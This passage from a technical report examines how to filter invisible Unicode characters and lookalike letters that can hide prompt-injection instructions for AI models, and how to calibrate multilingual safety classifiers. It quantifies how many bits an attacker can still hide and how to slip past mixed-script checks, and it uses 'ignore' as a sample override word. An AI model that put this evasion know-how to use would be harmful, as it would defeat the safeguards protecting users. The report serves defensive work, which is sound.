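The ZWNJ in می‌خواهم ("I want") sits between ی and خ. Both letters are dual-joining, so the word passes. "Ignore" with a ZWNJ after the "g" fails because both neighbours are non-joining and neither is a virama.

The original wording was unclear about how to handle a name that contains several ZWNJs. A correction by Fältström (2012), in *RFC Errata*, requires software to test each one separately and accept the name only if all pass. Otherwise, a name with one correctly placed ZWNJ could be accepted with any number of misplaced ones.

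The pattern has a gap that matters in prose but not in domain names, which can't contain tag characters. *Rules for ZWJ and ZWNJ*, an email discussion from the drafting of the rules, quotes the Unicode data file on joining types, which treats every format character as transparent by default. That includes ZWSP and the tag characters, so a ZWNJ would still match the pattern with a hundred tag characters beside it. A check for prose should therefore skip only visible marks when it looks for the neighbouring letters, and test every other invisible character separately.

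Klensin (2010), in *Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)*, states that the domain-name system is for names, "not free text". The document's joiner rules are still a good starting point for a filter, because they describe how scripts work rather than how domain names work.

### What Unicode's security standard adds

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39; Davis and Suignard, 2025) covers identifiers more generally, such as usernames and variable names. The standard has excluded both joiners by default since Unicode 15.0. But Davis and Suignard warn that excluding them entirely makes some common words impossible to write correctly, and they give rules for developers who want to allow the joiners.

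In one of its examples, deleting the ZWNJ changes the Persian word نامه‌ای ("a letter") into نامهای ("names"). Another example is the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി, which is wrong without its ZWNJ.

The rules resemble Faltstrom's but are stricter. A ZWNJ after a virama must also have a letter after it, and a ZWJ can't come directly before a vowel sign. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), a draft of the same standard, also requires the whole sequence to belong to one script and be in normalised form. It says the rules aim to allow joiners where normal text needs them and exclude as many as possible where they make no visible difference.

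Davis and Suignard point out that the rules are too loose for Tamil. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the joiners the rules allow there would be invisible. They suggest that developers permit that one sequence and reject the rest.

The standard also helps with lookalike letters by sorting identifiers into six levels according to how they mix scripts. To find the level, software lists the scripts that each character can belong to and checks whether all the characters share one. Chinese characters and both Japanese syllabaries count as "Japanese", so ordinary Japanese words aren't treated as mixed. Joiners and punctuation count as belonging to every script. The table applies the levels to single words.

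| Level | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation | ignore |
| Single script | One script, or the Japanese or Korean combination | сахар ("sugar") |
| Highly restrictive | Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | Google에서 ("at Google") |
| Moderately restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Greek and Cyrillic | PDFها ("PDFs" in Persian) |
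| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | TGFβ, "ignоre" with a Cyrillic "о" |
| Unrestricted | Characters outside the approved list too | می‌خواهم |

A filter that accepted the first four levels would pass the Korean and Persian words, which a simple ban on mixed scripts would block. The filter would still flag both the protein name TGFβ and the disguised "ignоre". Developers could easily miss the problem in the last row. The approved list leaves out ZWNJ by default, so a correctly spelled Persian verb falls into the least trusted level unless the developer adds ZWNJ back.

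A better way to catch "ignоre" is to compare it with the words a filter searches for. Davis and Suignard describe a conversion, called a skeleton, that deletes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard lookalike, so "ignore" and "ignоre" have the same skeleton. A developer could convert both the message and the filter's word list, then look for matches. This would catch the disguised word but leave TGFβ and PR-менеджер ("PR manager") alone, because neither resembles a word on the list.

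The skeleton should be a temporary copy. Davis and Suignard warn developers not to use it as a cleaned version of the text, because it can be a jumble of scripts. Barach's résumé filter has a similar flaw, because it passes its converted text to the model.

### ICANN's panels and top-level domains

ICANN has written detailed rules for top-level domains, the last part of a web address, such as ".com". For each script, a panel of people who knew it proposed which letters to allow, which to treat as interchangeable and where each could appear. A central panel of experts then reviewed and combined the proposals.

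The panels wrote their rules in a format that software can read. Davis and Suignard explain that this format can restrict a character to listed sequences or to a particular context. It can also block a new name that differs from an existing one only by an interchangeable letter. They recommend context rules especially for Indic scripts, to limit names to those that software can display distinctly.

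The top-level rules exclude both joiners, as well as digits, hyphens and historic letters. No top-level domain can contain ශ්‍රී, so Sri Lanka's Sinhala domain is .ලංකා ("Lanka"). This is a minor restriction for a country, which needs only one such name and can choose a word without a joiner, but a person writing a message can't reasonably avoid every word that needs one.

ICANN's Sinhala rules for lower-level domains are closer to what prose needs, because they allow ZWJ in listed sequences. A filter could use a similar list instead of a general context rule. This would leave fewer places to hide information, but the filter would reject any legitimate sequence missing from the list.

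### Lists of emoji and letters

Unicode publishes lists of emoji sequences, which a check can use to recognise legitimate joiners and tag characters. For example, AWS gives the sequence for the flag of England as a black flag followed by five tag characters that spell "gbeng" and an end tag. A check that recognises this exact sequence can keep the flag and delete tag characters everywhere else. Allowing any tags after any emoji would be unsafe, because an attacker could hide a whole message in them.

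The Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), Unicode's database of language conventions, lists the characters that each language normally uses. Davis and Suignard suggest an optional test of whether every character in an identifier appears in the list for at least one language. In ordinary prose, the lists are more useful for recognising a language than for blocking text. For example, Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard often contains the Arabic forms of ی and ک. A strict check against the standard Persian letters would flag this text, although Persian readers could read it easily.

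Developers have to keep these lists up to date. Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026) reports that the September release added three scripts and nine emoji. A check using an older copy of the lists would flag a new emoji sequence as suspicious. In October, the Unicode Consortium (2026) released ICU 79, a free software library that includes the new data. Installing a current programming language may not be enough. Nemecek and colleagues used Unicode 17 data in their watermarking study, but Python's normalisation library still had version 14, so it didn't recognise 158 of their 8,275 substitute characters.

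### A check in pseudocode

The check below combines these rules. It treats a character as invisible if Unicode gives it the property "default ignorable". This property suits the task better than the format category (Cf) because it leaves out visible format characters, such as the Arabic year sign, and includes variation selectors.

```
CHECK(text)
  copy = normalised text         # test the copy, edit the original
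  for each emoji sequence in copy that is on Unicode's list:
      mark its invisible characters KEEP
  for each remaining run of invisible characters:
      if it is one character, or the same character twice:
          mark the first with the result of TEST
          mark the repeat, if any, REMOVE
      else:
          mark the whole run SUSPECT
  for each script in copy:
      if its KEEP characters exceed limit[script]:
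          mark the text DENSE
  CHOOSE

TEST(character, left, right)     # left and right: nearest visible
                                 # characters
  ZWNJ, with left and right in one script:
      KEEP if left is a virama and right is a letter
      KEEP if left joins forward and right joins back,
           skipping vowel marks
  ZWJ, with left and right in one script:
      KEEP if left is a virama and right is not a vowel sign
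  left-to-right, right-to-left or Arabic letter mark:
      KEEP if the paragraph contains right-to-left letters
  variation selector:
      KEEP if Unicode lists this selector after left
  in every other case:
      SUSPECT

CHOOSE
  delete all REMOVE and SUSPECT characters
  if the text is DENSE, or 20 or more characters were SUSPECT,
  or any SUSPECT character was a tag:
      reveal the characters to the writer or a reviewer
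      block if a stranger wrote the text and the AI can act on it
  else:
      log any deletions and forward the text
```

The check identifies the script from the neighbouring characters, so it doesn't need to know the language of the whole message. If an English email quotes one Persian sentence, the check applies the Persian rule only to that sentence. Spaces and punctuation count as part of either script.

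The check passes می‌خواهم and ශ්‍රී to the model unchanged. The ZWNJ inside "ignore" is SUSPECT, so the check deletes it, logs the deletion and forwards the text. Filters that search for words should run after this step, because the deletion restores "ignore". The 96 invisible characters that Graves used to hide "Reply VIOLET" form one long run. The check deletes them all and reports the text, and it may block the text if the AI system is reading a stranger's web page.

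The limit of 20 is only a starting value. In Graves's binary encoding, 20 characters can hide just two letters. Tag characters have a stricter limit because each one can hide a whole letter, and they have hardly any ordinary use outside flags.

The density limits should be different for each script. Invisible characters make up 8% of the code points in the Persian for "I want to see the houses", 10% in the Sinhala for "Sri Lanka", and 15% in the Khmer for "I study Khmer", so a single limit of 5% would flag all three. A developer can set each limit from ordinary text in that script. The limits should apply only to texts of perhaps 200 characters or more, because one joiner in a short message produces a high percentage.

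The code leaves out paired direction controls. Davis and Suignard's rule for email display names could help here. It permits the three single direction marks but bans controls that affect a stretch of text, because these could reorder characters outside the name. In prose, a check could keep matched pairs, delete unmatched controls and treat overrides as suspicious.

### Where the rules fail in prose

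In 2007, the Unicode Consortium proposed contexts for the joiners and asked reviewers whether any other contexts required these characters. Ordinary prose includes several other contexts that do.

The domain-name rule rejects a ZWNJ after a letter that never joins the next one, but Persian writers may type one there out of habit. For example, کار‌ها ("jobs") has the same plural ending as خانه‌ها ("houses"), so a writer used to typing ZWNJ before that ending may type it in both. The ZWNJ in کار‌ها makes no visible difference because ر never joins the next letter. The same happens in PDF‌ها, because Latin letters don't join either. There seems to be no published count of how often Persian writers do this.

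The check can delete these ZWNJs, since the word looks the same without them. Keeping them would be riskier because letters such as ا and ر are very common in Persian, and an exception for all such letters would give an attacker many places to add a ZWNJ that no reader would notice.

**ZWJ in Arabic script.** Saleh (2008) noted in *ZWNJ and CONTEXT* that the draft domain-name rules had no rule for ZWJ in Arabic script. The final version has none either. Persian writers use ZWJ in ه‍.ش, an abbreviation for the Iranian calendar, to give ه the shape it has at the beginning of a word. The check should keep a ZWJ if the letter before it can join to a following letter and no letter comes after the ZWJ.

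In Bengali "r" with ya-phalaa, as in র‍্যাশ ("rash"), the ZWJ comes before the virama, so it fails both Faltstrom's rule and the basic rule in UTS #39. Davis and Suignard let developers allow a joiner between a letter and a virama where it changes the appearance, but they leave open whether the distinction is important enough for identifiers. It is clearly important in prose, both for Bengali spelling and for Sinhala letters that touch.

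In Bengali text, the check can keep the ZWJ after "r" and delete it after other consonants, where it has no visible effect.

**ZWSP in Khmer.** Domain names can't contain ZWSP, since they don't need line breaks. In prose, the check should accept a single ZWSP between two Khmer characters if a new syllable could begin there. The same exception can cover Thai, Lao and Burmese, although a developer should test it on text in each language.

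These exceptions add the following lines to TEST, before its final "in every other case":

```
  ZWNJ:
      in Tamil: KEEP only in the sequence that needs it, else REMOVE
                # this line overrides the general virama rule
      REMOVE if left or right is in Arabic script
  ZWJ:
      KEEP if left is an Arabic-script letter that joins forward
           and right is not a letter
      KEEP if left is Bengali "r" and right is virama + "y"
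      REMOVE if left is another Bengali consonant
             and right is virama + "y"
      KEEP if left is a Sinhala letter and right is virama + letter
  ZWSP:
      KEEP if left and right are both Khmer, Thai, Lao or Burmese,
           left is not a virama and right is a letter
  Mongolian selector or vowel separator:
      KEEP after a Mongolian letter
  soft hyphen:
      REMOVE
```

The soft hyphen, an invisible character that marks where a word may be split, is common on English web pages. Without the last line, the check would treat a page with 20 of them as an attack.

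| Text | Neighbours of the invisible character | Domain-name rule | Revised check |
|---|---|---|---|
| می‌خواهم ("I want") | Two dual-joining letters | Passes | Kept |
| ශ්‍රී ("Sri") | Virama, letter | Passes | Kept |
| کار‌ها ("jobs") | Right-joining letter, dual-joining letter | Fails | Deleted, with no visible change |
| র‍্যাশ ("rash") | Letter "r", virama | Fails | Kept |
| ភាសា​ខ្មែរ ("Khmer language") | Vowel sign, letter | Fails | Kept |
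| "ignore" with ZWNJ | Two Latin letters | Fails | Deleted and logged |

Some specialised writing will still lose characters. Davis and Suignard designed their contexts for modern everyday use, such as newspapers and street signs, and left out religious texts and teaching materials. The grapheme joiner in biblical Hebrew would need its own rule. A Bengali writer who uses a joiner to request an older letter style would get the font's default style instead.

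### How much can an attacker still hide?

A context rule can't show why a writer put a character in a permitted place. Where ZWNJ is optional, a writer can hide one bit, a 0 or a 1, by including it or leaving it out. The rule reduces how much a text can hide but doesn't prevent hiding entirely.

Nemecek and colleagues measured how much a watermark could hide without any such rule. For most scripts, they inserted any of four invisible characters: ZWSP, ZWNJ, ZWJ and the word joiner (U+2060), which prevents a line break. In Arabic script and in the South and Southeast Asian scripts that combine consonants, they left out ZWNJ and ZWJ, because these would change the letters' shapes. With at most one insertion in each gap between characters, the capacity is:

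bits per character = gaps per character × log₂(number of invisible characters + 1)

The "+ 1" represents the choice to insert nothing. There are about 0.99 gaps per character, so four invisible characters give 2.30 bits per character and two give 1.57. An attacker who didn't care about appearance could use all four in any script. Putting long runs in a single gap, as Graves did, would remove the upper limit on bits per character, so the limit on runs is probably the most useful part of the check.

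In English, the check removes this capacity completely, because it doesn't allow any of the four characters between Latin letters. What remains in other scripts depends on how many positions the rules permit:

- **Persian:** The sentences in the study contain about 1.7 ZWNJs each. If an attacker used only the places where ZWNJ belongs, hiding the 96 bits of "Reply VIOLET" would take about 56 sentences. Adding ZWNJs elsewhere within words would visibly separate letters that should join.
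- **Khmer:** The sentence "I study Khmer" has six places where the check would accept a ZWSP, so it could hold six bits. With the study's two invisible characters and no context rule, it could hold about 25. Hiding the same 96 bits would take 16 sentences of this length.
- **Tamil:** Viramas make up 14.4% of the characters in the study's Tamil text. If the check allowed ZWNJ, ZWJ or nothing after each one, the capacity would be up to 0.144 × log₂3, or 0.23 bits per character. That is a tenth of the unrestricted capacity, but 420 characters could still hold the 96 bits. The special rule for Tamil closes most of this gap.

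A message spread this thinly would be hard for a model to follow. Without outside help, the models in Graves's test rarely obeyed instructions hidden with even a much simpler encoding. Newer models may decode more, and two people who have agreed on a code don't need the model to understand it. Density limits help in both cases. A developer who needs stronger protection could also delete optional characters such as ZWSP from the copy sent to the model and keep them in the user's document.

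### Lookalikes and gaps in the lists

A check for invisible characters misses information hidden in lookalike characters. In the watermarking study, English could hold a total of 7.09 bits of hidden information per character, and 4.78 of those came from swapping visible letters, digits and spaces for similar ones. Khmer had the lowest total, at 2.14 bits, with only 0.57 from lookalikes. Nine South Asian languages averaged 2.93 bits in total.

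The low figures for South and Southeast Asia don't mean that scripts from these regions have few lookalikes. Nemecek and colleagues took many of their substitutes from the list in UTS #39, which volunteers compiled partly by hand. The list has few entries for Indic scripts, or for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Davis and Suignard acknowledge that South and Southeast Asian scripts need special attention. A filter that relies on the list should therefore miss more disguised words in Bengali than in English.

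Better lists wouldn't remove the whole difference between scripts. Unicode has many extra versions of Latin letters, such as the wide forms used in East Asian text and the styled letters used in mathematics, but hardly any of Bengali or Khmer letters. The study's figures based on these variants come from systematic tables rather than the incomplete list, and they also differ sharply between scripts.

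Checking for mixed scripts can partly make up for the shortage. Many of the listed lookalikes for Bengali letters come from Tirhuta, a related script, so a Bengali word that contains one mixes two scripts. In the study, removing foreign-script letters from words at the "highly restrictive" level eliminated 47% of the lookalike capacity in Bengali but only 6% in English. English keeps more because most of its substitutes are styled Latin letters or symbols that don't count as another script.

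A careful attacker can get past the mixed-script check. In tests on English text, replacing every character that could be swapped made 94.7% of words fail the check. Skipping the swaps that would mix scripts within a word reduced this to 0.5%. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no hidden information.

To remove the watermarks completely, Nemecek and colleagues combined the skeleton with two other conversions, which replaced styled letters and unusual spaces with ordinary ones. Their watermark detector then did no better than chance in any of the 40 language varieties. A developer could give a converted copy to a filter that searches for known attack phrases, but the chatbot would need the original because the conversions damage too much ordinary text.

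### Stripping compared with blocking

The best response to an invisible character depends on the cost of being wrong. The costs are different for each of the four options:

| Response | If the character was legitimate | If it was part of hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | No cost | The model receives the hidden text |
| Remove | The spelling, and occasionally the meaning, may change without notice | The hidden text is gone, but the visible text still reaches the model |
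| Reveal | Someone spends a few seconds looking at it | A person can recognise the attack, if anyone looks |
| Block | The writer gets no answer | Neither the hidden nor the visible text reaches the model |

Removing all invisible characters is easy to implement but does considerable harm to people writing in Persian, Sinhala and Marathi. Removing only those that fail the context test does much less harm, because most of them have no visible effect. It also gives the same protection against hidden text in those positions as blocking would.

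Blocking also stops any visible instructions that accompany the hidden ones, and it alerts the developer to an attack. These benefits are greatest when an AI agent that can send email or spend money is reading text from a stranger, and small when a person is chatting with a model that has no tools.

Suppose that 100,000 texts include 10 with hidden instructions and 500 with a harmless stray invisible character, perhaps left over from copying and pasting. Blocking every text that fails the context test would stop the 10 attacks but also block the 500 harmless texts. Removing the invisible characters instead would eliminate the hidden instructions without blocking any texts. If each attack contained a long run of invisible characters and none of the harmless texts did, the developer could block the 10 attacks and remove the stray characters from the other 500 texts.

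AWS offers ways to block text containing tag characters or delete the characters, and recommends its deletion code if blocking doesn't suit the application. Either way, the product should tell writers when it has changed or refused their text, so they can report rules that handle their language badly.

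## How can classifiers be corrected where labelled text is scarce?

Developers can fix an invisible-character check by editing its rules, but a learned classifier has no rules to edit. The obvious remedy is to retrain it on thousands of messages that native speakers have labelled harmful or harmless, but such data rarely exists for languages like Burmese or Amharic. Developers therefore try to reuse what the classifier has learned from other text. They can translate English training data, translate incoming messages into English, convert messages into a script the classifier handles well, or move the classifier's threshold. Moving the threshold takes the least work, but it works only if the classifier already scores most harmful texts above most harmless ones.

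### Translating the training data in pairs

HaloGuard's developers used the first method on a large scale. For each type of harm, a language model wrote a harmful English prompt and a harmless one on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect an accelerant. Other language models then translated both prompts into 46 languages. If both are translated successfully, Devanagari letters and the Hindi word for "accelerant" appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, so neither predicts the label.

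The translators had to use natural wording and the standard script, which for Hindi meant Devanagari, not Latin letters. The BanglaShield experiments suggest that a model trained on such data will handle romanised Hindi badly. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that the data only partly cover mixtures such as Hindi with English. The translators also had to name the tone of each prompt before translating it, because language models tend to turn slang into polished prose, and the classifier could learn to use that polish when classifying prompts.

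Translation can upset the balance between the twins, because a language model may refuse to translate a harmful prompt and its refusal then enters the data in place of the translation. The developers noticed this when a Swahili refusal got past their English keyword search. They replaced the search with a filter that compares the meaning of each output with 16 standard refusals and deletes the output if the similarity is above 0.72. Refusals scored 0.85–0.95 and genuine translations 0.40–0.61, so the two groups are easy to separate.

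Another filter removes translations that repeat themselves, a common fault in languages with little digital text. It deletes a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of the words are distinct, or if any two-word phrase repeats at least four times. It made no mistakes on Tamil, Czech or Greek in a trial. But if it counts words by splitting text at spaces, it will skip most short prompts in Thai and Burmese, which are written without spaces between words.

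The last main filter is a language model that checks whether each harmful prompt is still harmful after translation. It rejects translations that soften, hedge or summarise the request. Without this check, a softened prompt would keep its "harmful" label and train the classifier to flag mild text.

This checker rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations in the Amharic trial. At that rate, 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would yield about 33 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. About 97% of the Amharic examples would then be harmless, and the classifier could learn to treat Amharic letters as a sign of safety, the reverse of its mistake with the Chinese sentence about the weather.

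The developers turned the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. This preserves the balance, but any softened prompts in those languages stay in the data labelled "harmful", which could cause false positives. The published results by language don't include any of the three.

### Why balance didn't remove the errors

HaloGuard still has a very high false-positive rate (FPR) in Hindi and Thai. Its data are less balanced than the method suggests, but this doesn't explain the false positives, because extra harmless examples should make them less likely. Even without the everyday prompts that have no harmful counterpart, only 34% of the Indic examples are harmful. Refusals can't fully explain this low share, because they typically removed 5–20% of the harmful prompts in a language, and even a 20% loss from an even split would leave 44%.

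A more likely explanation is that balance removes a misleading clue without supplying a better one. To separate the arson twins, the classifier has to recognise what the writer is asking for. If it can't do that in Hindi, it will give both prompts similar scores because they share alarming words, and it will flag both or neither, depending on the threshold. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each of its 75 labels, which combine a verdict with a type of harm, but it doesn't vary these thresholds by language. If its scores are too high in Hindi, no later step corrects them.

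The harmless prompt in each pair can also be mislabelled. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made pairs by replacing the harmful words in a prompt with blanks, translating the rest, and filling the blanks with either harmful or harmless words in the new language. The translator is less likely to refuse because it never receives a complete harmful request. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful.

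Such labels can badly distort a test. Suppose 35% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, and a filter flags all of those and 5% of the others. Its measured FPR would be 38%, although its true rate is 5%.

Some developers translate less, or not at all. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on translations into only 13 languages with plenty of text, on the assumption that what it learns will transfer to 100 languages. IndicGuard scored lower in languages missing from its training data, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

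Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, argue that translation loses local expressions and cultural meaning. They had language models write examples directly in each language, starting from local AI regulations. They covered Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, among others, but no South or Southeast Asian languages. Singapore's government uses a small classifier that Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *LionGuard 2*. It combines an existing multilingual model with good local data, so the developers don't need to retrain a large model. However, it only partially supports Tamil.

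### Translating each message into English

A developer can instead translate every incoming message into English and run an English classifier on the translation, which requires no labelled text in the original language. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on human-written posts and comments in 17 languages, using several translation systems and toxicity classifiers.

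As in the HateCheck tests, they scored each combination on how well it ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, where guessing scores 0.50. The best combination with translation beat the best classifier for the original text in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison excluded classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test data, which most developers wouldn't have. The table shows the languages with non-Latin scripts.

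| Language | Original text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Translation clearly helped in Ukrainian, Russian and Thai. The last six rows don't show whether it helped, although four of them count towards the 13 wins. Every score in those rows is below 0.50, which means the classifiers tended to rate harmless texts as more toxic than toxic ones. Weak classifiers alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because these are the best scores from many combinations. Reversed labels in the test data could produce it, and an apparent gain from translation might then be a loss.

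In seven languages, Bell and colleagues could also compare translation with a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test. Translation scored higher in three. In Russian, the specialised classifier scored 0.97 and translation 0.90. In Amharic, translation scored 0.99 and the classifier 0.88, which is surprising because the benefit of translation otherwise tended to grow with the amount of text in a language and the quality of the translator. If that tendency is general, translation helps least in the languages with the fewest alternatives.

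None of these scores is an FPR. Better ranking lets a developer reduce false positives without missing more toxic text, but only with a suitable threshold. A threshold chosen for English comments may not suit translated Thai ones.

The translator can also refuse to translate toxic posts. Llama 3.1, one of the models in the study, sometimes did this, most often in Thai. If the application passes the refusal to the classifier, it scores a polite English apology instead of the post and misses the abuse. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language, but it also made toxicity detection worse in some languages with little text.

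### What translation loses

Bell and colleagues point out that slurs and taboo words often have no equivalent in another language, and that abusive posts frequently mix languages or use unusual spellings. Their Arabic test set consists of posts in Levantine dialect. The 16-language comparison left out classifiers trained on data from the test's own source. Among the rest, Arabic is the only language in which a classifier that worked well on the original text beat translation. This may be because translation loses the dialect, but the study didn't test this.

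Harmless text can also seem harmful when translated into English. A translator that always renders "shaheed" as "martyr" would repeat the mistake in Meta's old rule, because an English classifier could not recover the word's other meanings.

A change of tone can alter some filters' decisions even when the meaning stays the same. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that approve or block each step an AI agent takes. When they rewrote users' English requests in a politer and wordier style, the false positive rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for one small guard and rose by 3.0 for another, while the strongest guards' rates barely changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translation as a possible remedy for guards that block too many harmless steps in other languages, but they didn't test it. A translator that makes casual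 Hindi sound formal could similarly raise or lower a small guard's false positive rate.

### Converting the script

Changing only the script keeps the writer's own words. The best evidence comes from Kazakh, which people write mainly in Cyrillic although Kazakhstan is officially moving to a Latin alphabet. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested detectors for machine-written text, not harmful text. A false positive here is a human text flagged as machine-written, which could lead to a student being accused of cheating.

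Ozaman collected 3,811 human-written passages published before the release of ChatGPT, along with text from nine AI models and translation systems. Its main detector, a multilingual model trained on part of this collection, caught 98.8% of the Cyrillic text from the AI models whose text it had trained on. When Ozaman converted machine-written passages to the Latin alphabet, the detector caught none. A simple program that mapped the letters back to Cyrillic before scoring raised detection to 99.0%, and the detector flagged only 0.4% of human passages after the same treatment.

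The unfamiliar script caused this detector to miss machine text rather than wrongly flag human text. Some other detectors did wrongly flag human text, so conversion can also prevent false positives. Of the 20 detectors that Ozaman tested without script handling, 17 caught almost no machine text in Latin letters, and the other three caught more only by also flagging 15–85% of the human text.

The program also converts Latin lookalikes inside Cyrillic words to Cyrillic letters. Swapping 10% of the eligible letters for lookalikes cut detection from 99.0% to 63.3%, and the program restored it to 99.0%. Flagging the lookalikes would have been a mistake because 5.2% of the human passages contain them, usually a Latin "i" typed for the Kazakh "і". The detector flagged none of the 103 human test passages that contained lookalikes, before or after conversion.

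Ozaman also varied the script in training, converting a quarter of the training passages to Latin letters and adding lookalike characters to a fifth. The retrained detector caught 98.2% of machine-generated text in Latin letters without converting it first, and 99.7% with conversion. At the default threshold, its false positive rate on ordinary human passages fell from 7.6% to 4.6%. On 50-word excerpts, however, the false positive rate at a stricter threshold rose from 1.0% to 5.6%. Many chat messages are shorter than 50 words, so a developer who uses this method should test it on short texts.

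Kazakh is an easy case because a program had produced the Latin text by fixed rules that another program could reverse. People romanise less consistently. A "t" in romanised Hindi may stand for either त or ट, and a reader can tell which only by recognising the word. Converting romanised Hindi to Devanagari would therefore require a model that predicts the intended word, and its errors could turn harmless words into offensive ones.

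Most filters flagged harmless Bangla more often when it was written in Latin letters than in Bangla script. Converting romanised Bangla into Bangla script would therefore be a more promising test than the reverse, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Moving the threshold

Ozaman's detector ranked machine text above human text almost perfectly, but its default threshold of 0.5 was too low and flagged 76 of every 1,000 human passages. Ozaman then took 391 human passages on topics absent from the training data and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. On new passages, that threshold flagged 8 in every 1,000, with a 95% interval of 1 to 37. The interval is wide because 1% of 391 is only about four passages, so a few unusual texts determine the threshold.

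The higher threshold made the detector miss more machine text, mostly from unfamiliar sources. Detection fell from 100.0% to 98.8% for AI models whose text it had trained on, and from 85.9% to 47.1% for KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan whose text it hadn't trained on. A harm classifier with a higher threshold could similarly keep catching familiar insults but miss new slang or a local slur.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that ranks texts badly. Ozaman tested five public detectors trained on English, and one flagged 81.4% of the human-written Kazakh passages. With thresholds meant to flag only 1% of human-written text, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written text.

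An invented example shows why developers can't use harmless text alone to tell which kind of classifier they have. The filter uses a threshold of 0.50 for English and gives higher scores in languages A and B.

| Language | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 |
| A | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
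| B | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the filter catches every harmful text, but it also flags one of five harmless texts in English and three of five in each of A and B. Raising the threshold to 0.75 for A and B lowers their FPR to the English rate of 20%. The filter still catches all four harmful texts in A, but it misses two of four in B, raising the false-negative rate (FNR) there from 0% to 50%.

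The scores for harmless text are identical in A and B, so a developer with only harmless text would choose 0.75 for both and miss the damage in B. Even a few dozen harmful examples, checked by someone who speaks the language, would reveal a difference this large.

Combined scores such as F1 don't replace this check, because a filter that flags too much harmless text in both prompts and answers could score similarly on the two. Bramhecha and colleagues nonetheless infer that IndicGuard has a well-calibrated threshold because its average F1 is almost the same for prompts (0.880) and answers (0.885).

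### Should each language have its own threshold?

The main argument for separate thresholds is that a single threshold already treats languages differently, as it did with French and Portuguese in the HateCheck tests. Separate thresholds could give writers in both languages about the same risk of a false positive, and the model would not need retraining.

The main argument against per-language thresholds is that they may not fix the more common problem. Many guard models both flag more harmless text and miss more harmful text in languages they handle badly. Raising the threshold for such a language spares some writers a false positive but exposes others in the same community to more abuse. Attackers might also exploit the most lenient threshold by writing in that language or adding a few sentences of it to an English message.

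Separate thresholds also require the software to identify the language. Ozaman kept only passages that a language-identification program labelled as Kazakh with at least 90% confidence, so the study's error rates exclude the texts that such a program is most likely to misidentify. Short messages can be impossible to assign to a single language. The greeting سلام has the same spelling in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, and a romanised Hindi sentence with three English nouns may be mistaken for English.

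Mistakes in identifying a message's language can push the false positive rate well above its target. Suppose the rate for Hindi is 1% with the Hindi threshold and 20% with the English one. If the software mistakes 10% of Hindi messages for English, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, almost three times the intended rate. The extra false positives would fall mainly on people who write short or mixed messages.

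Setting thresholds by script would avoid some of these errors, because software can read the script from the code points. But Hindi and Marathi would then share a threshold, as would Arabic, Persian and Urdu, and romanised text would get the English one. A developer could also use language-specific thresholds only when the language is identified with high confidence, and send messages to a larger model or a person when the language is uncertain and the score is borderline. This would limit the harm from misidentified languages, but it would cost more to run and delay messages from people who mix languages.

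Setting a separate threshold for each label in each language would also require 3,525 thresholds for HaloGuard, which has 75 labels and covers 47 languages. Text length also affects how often a given threshold flags text. At its default threshold, Ozaman's detector flagged 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts, compared with 7.6% of full passages. A single adjustment for each language, applied to all labels, would be much easier to estimate, but it would be wrong for some types of harm.

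A threshold can also become outdated even if nobody changes the filter. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), researchers further trained a small multilingual chatbot on harmless data. The share of its Korean answers that a guard model flagged then rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. Three of four human readers also found more harmful answers, but their increases were only about 40–75% as large as the guard's. The guard also flagged more answers to harmless prompts, so part of the rise probably came from false positives. A company that checked only English after the update would have missed them.

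## How can a false-positive rate be validated without a local corpus?

A developer can estimate a filter's false-positive rate (FPR) with harmless text alone, which public collections offer in hundreds of languages. A team with no Sinhala data of its own can therefore estimate how often its filter blocks ordinary Sinhala sentences, although public sentences differ from the messages people send to a chatbot. The false-negative rate (FNR) is much harder to measure because it requires harmful text that a speaker of the language has labelled.

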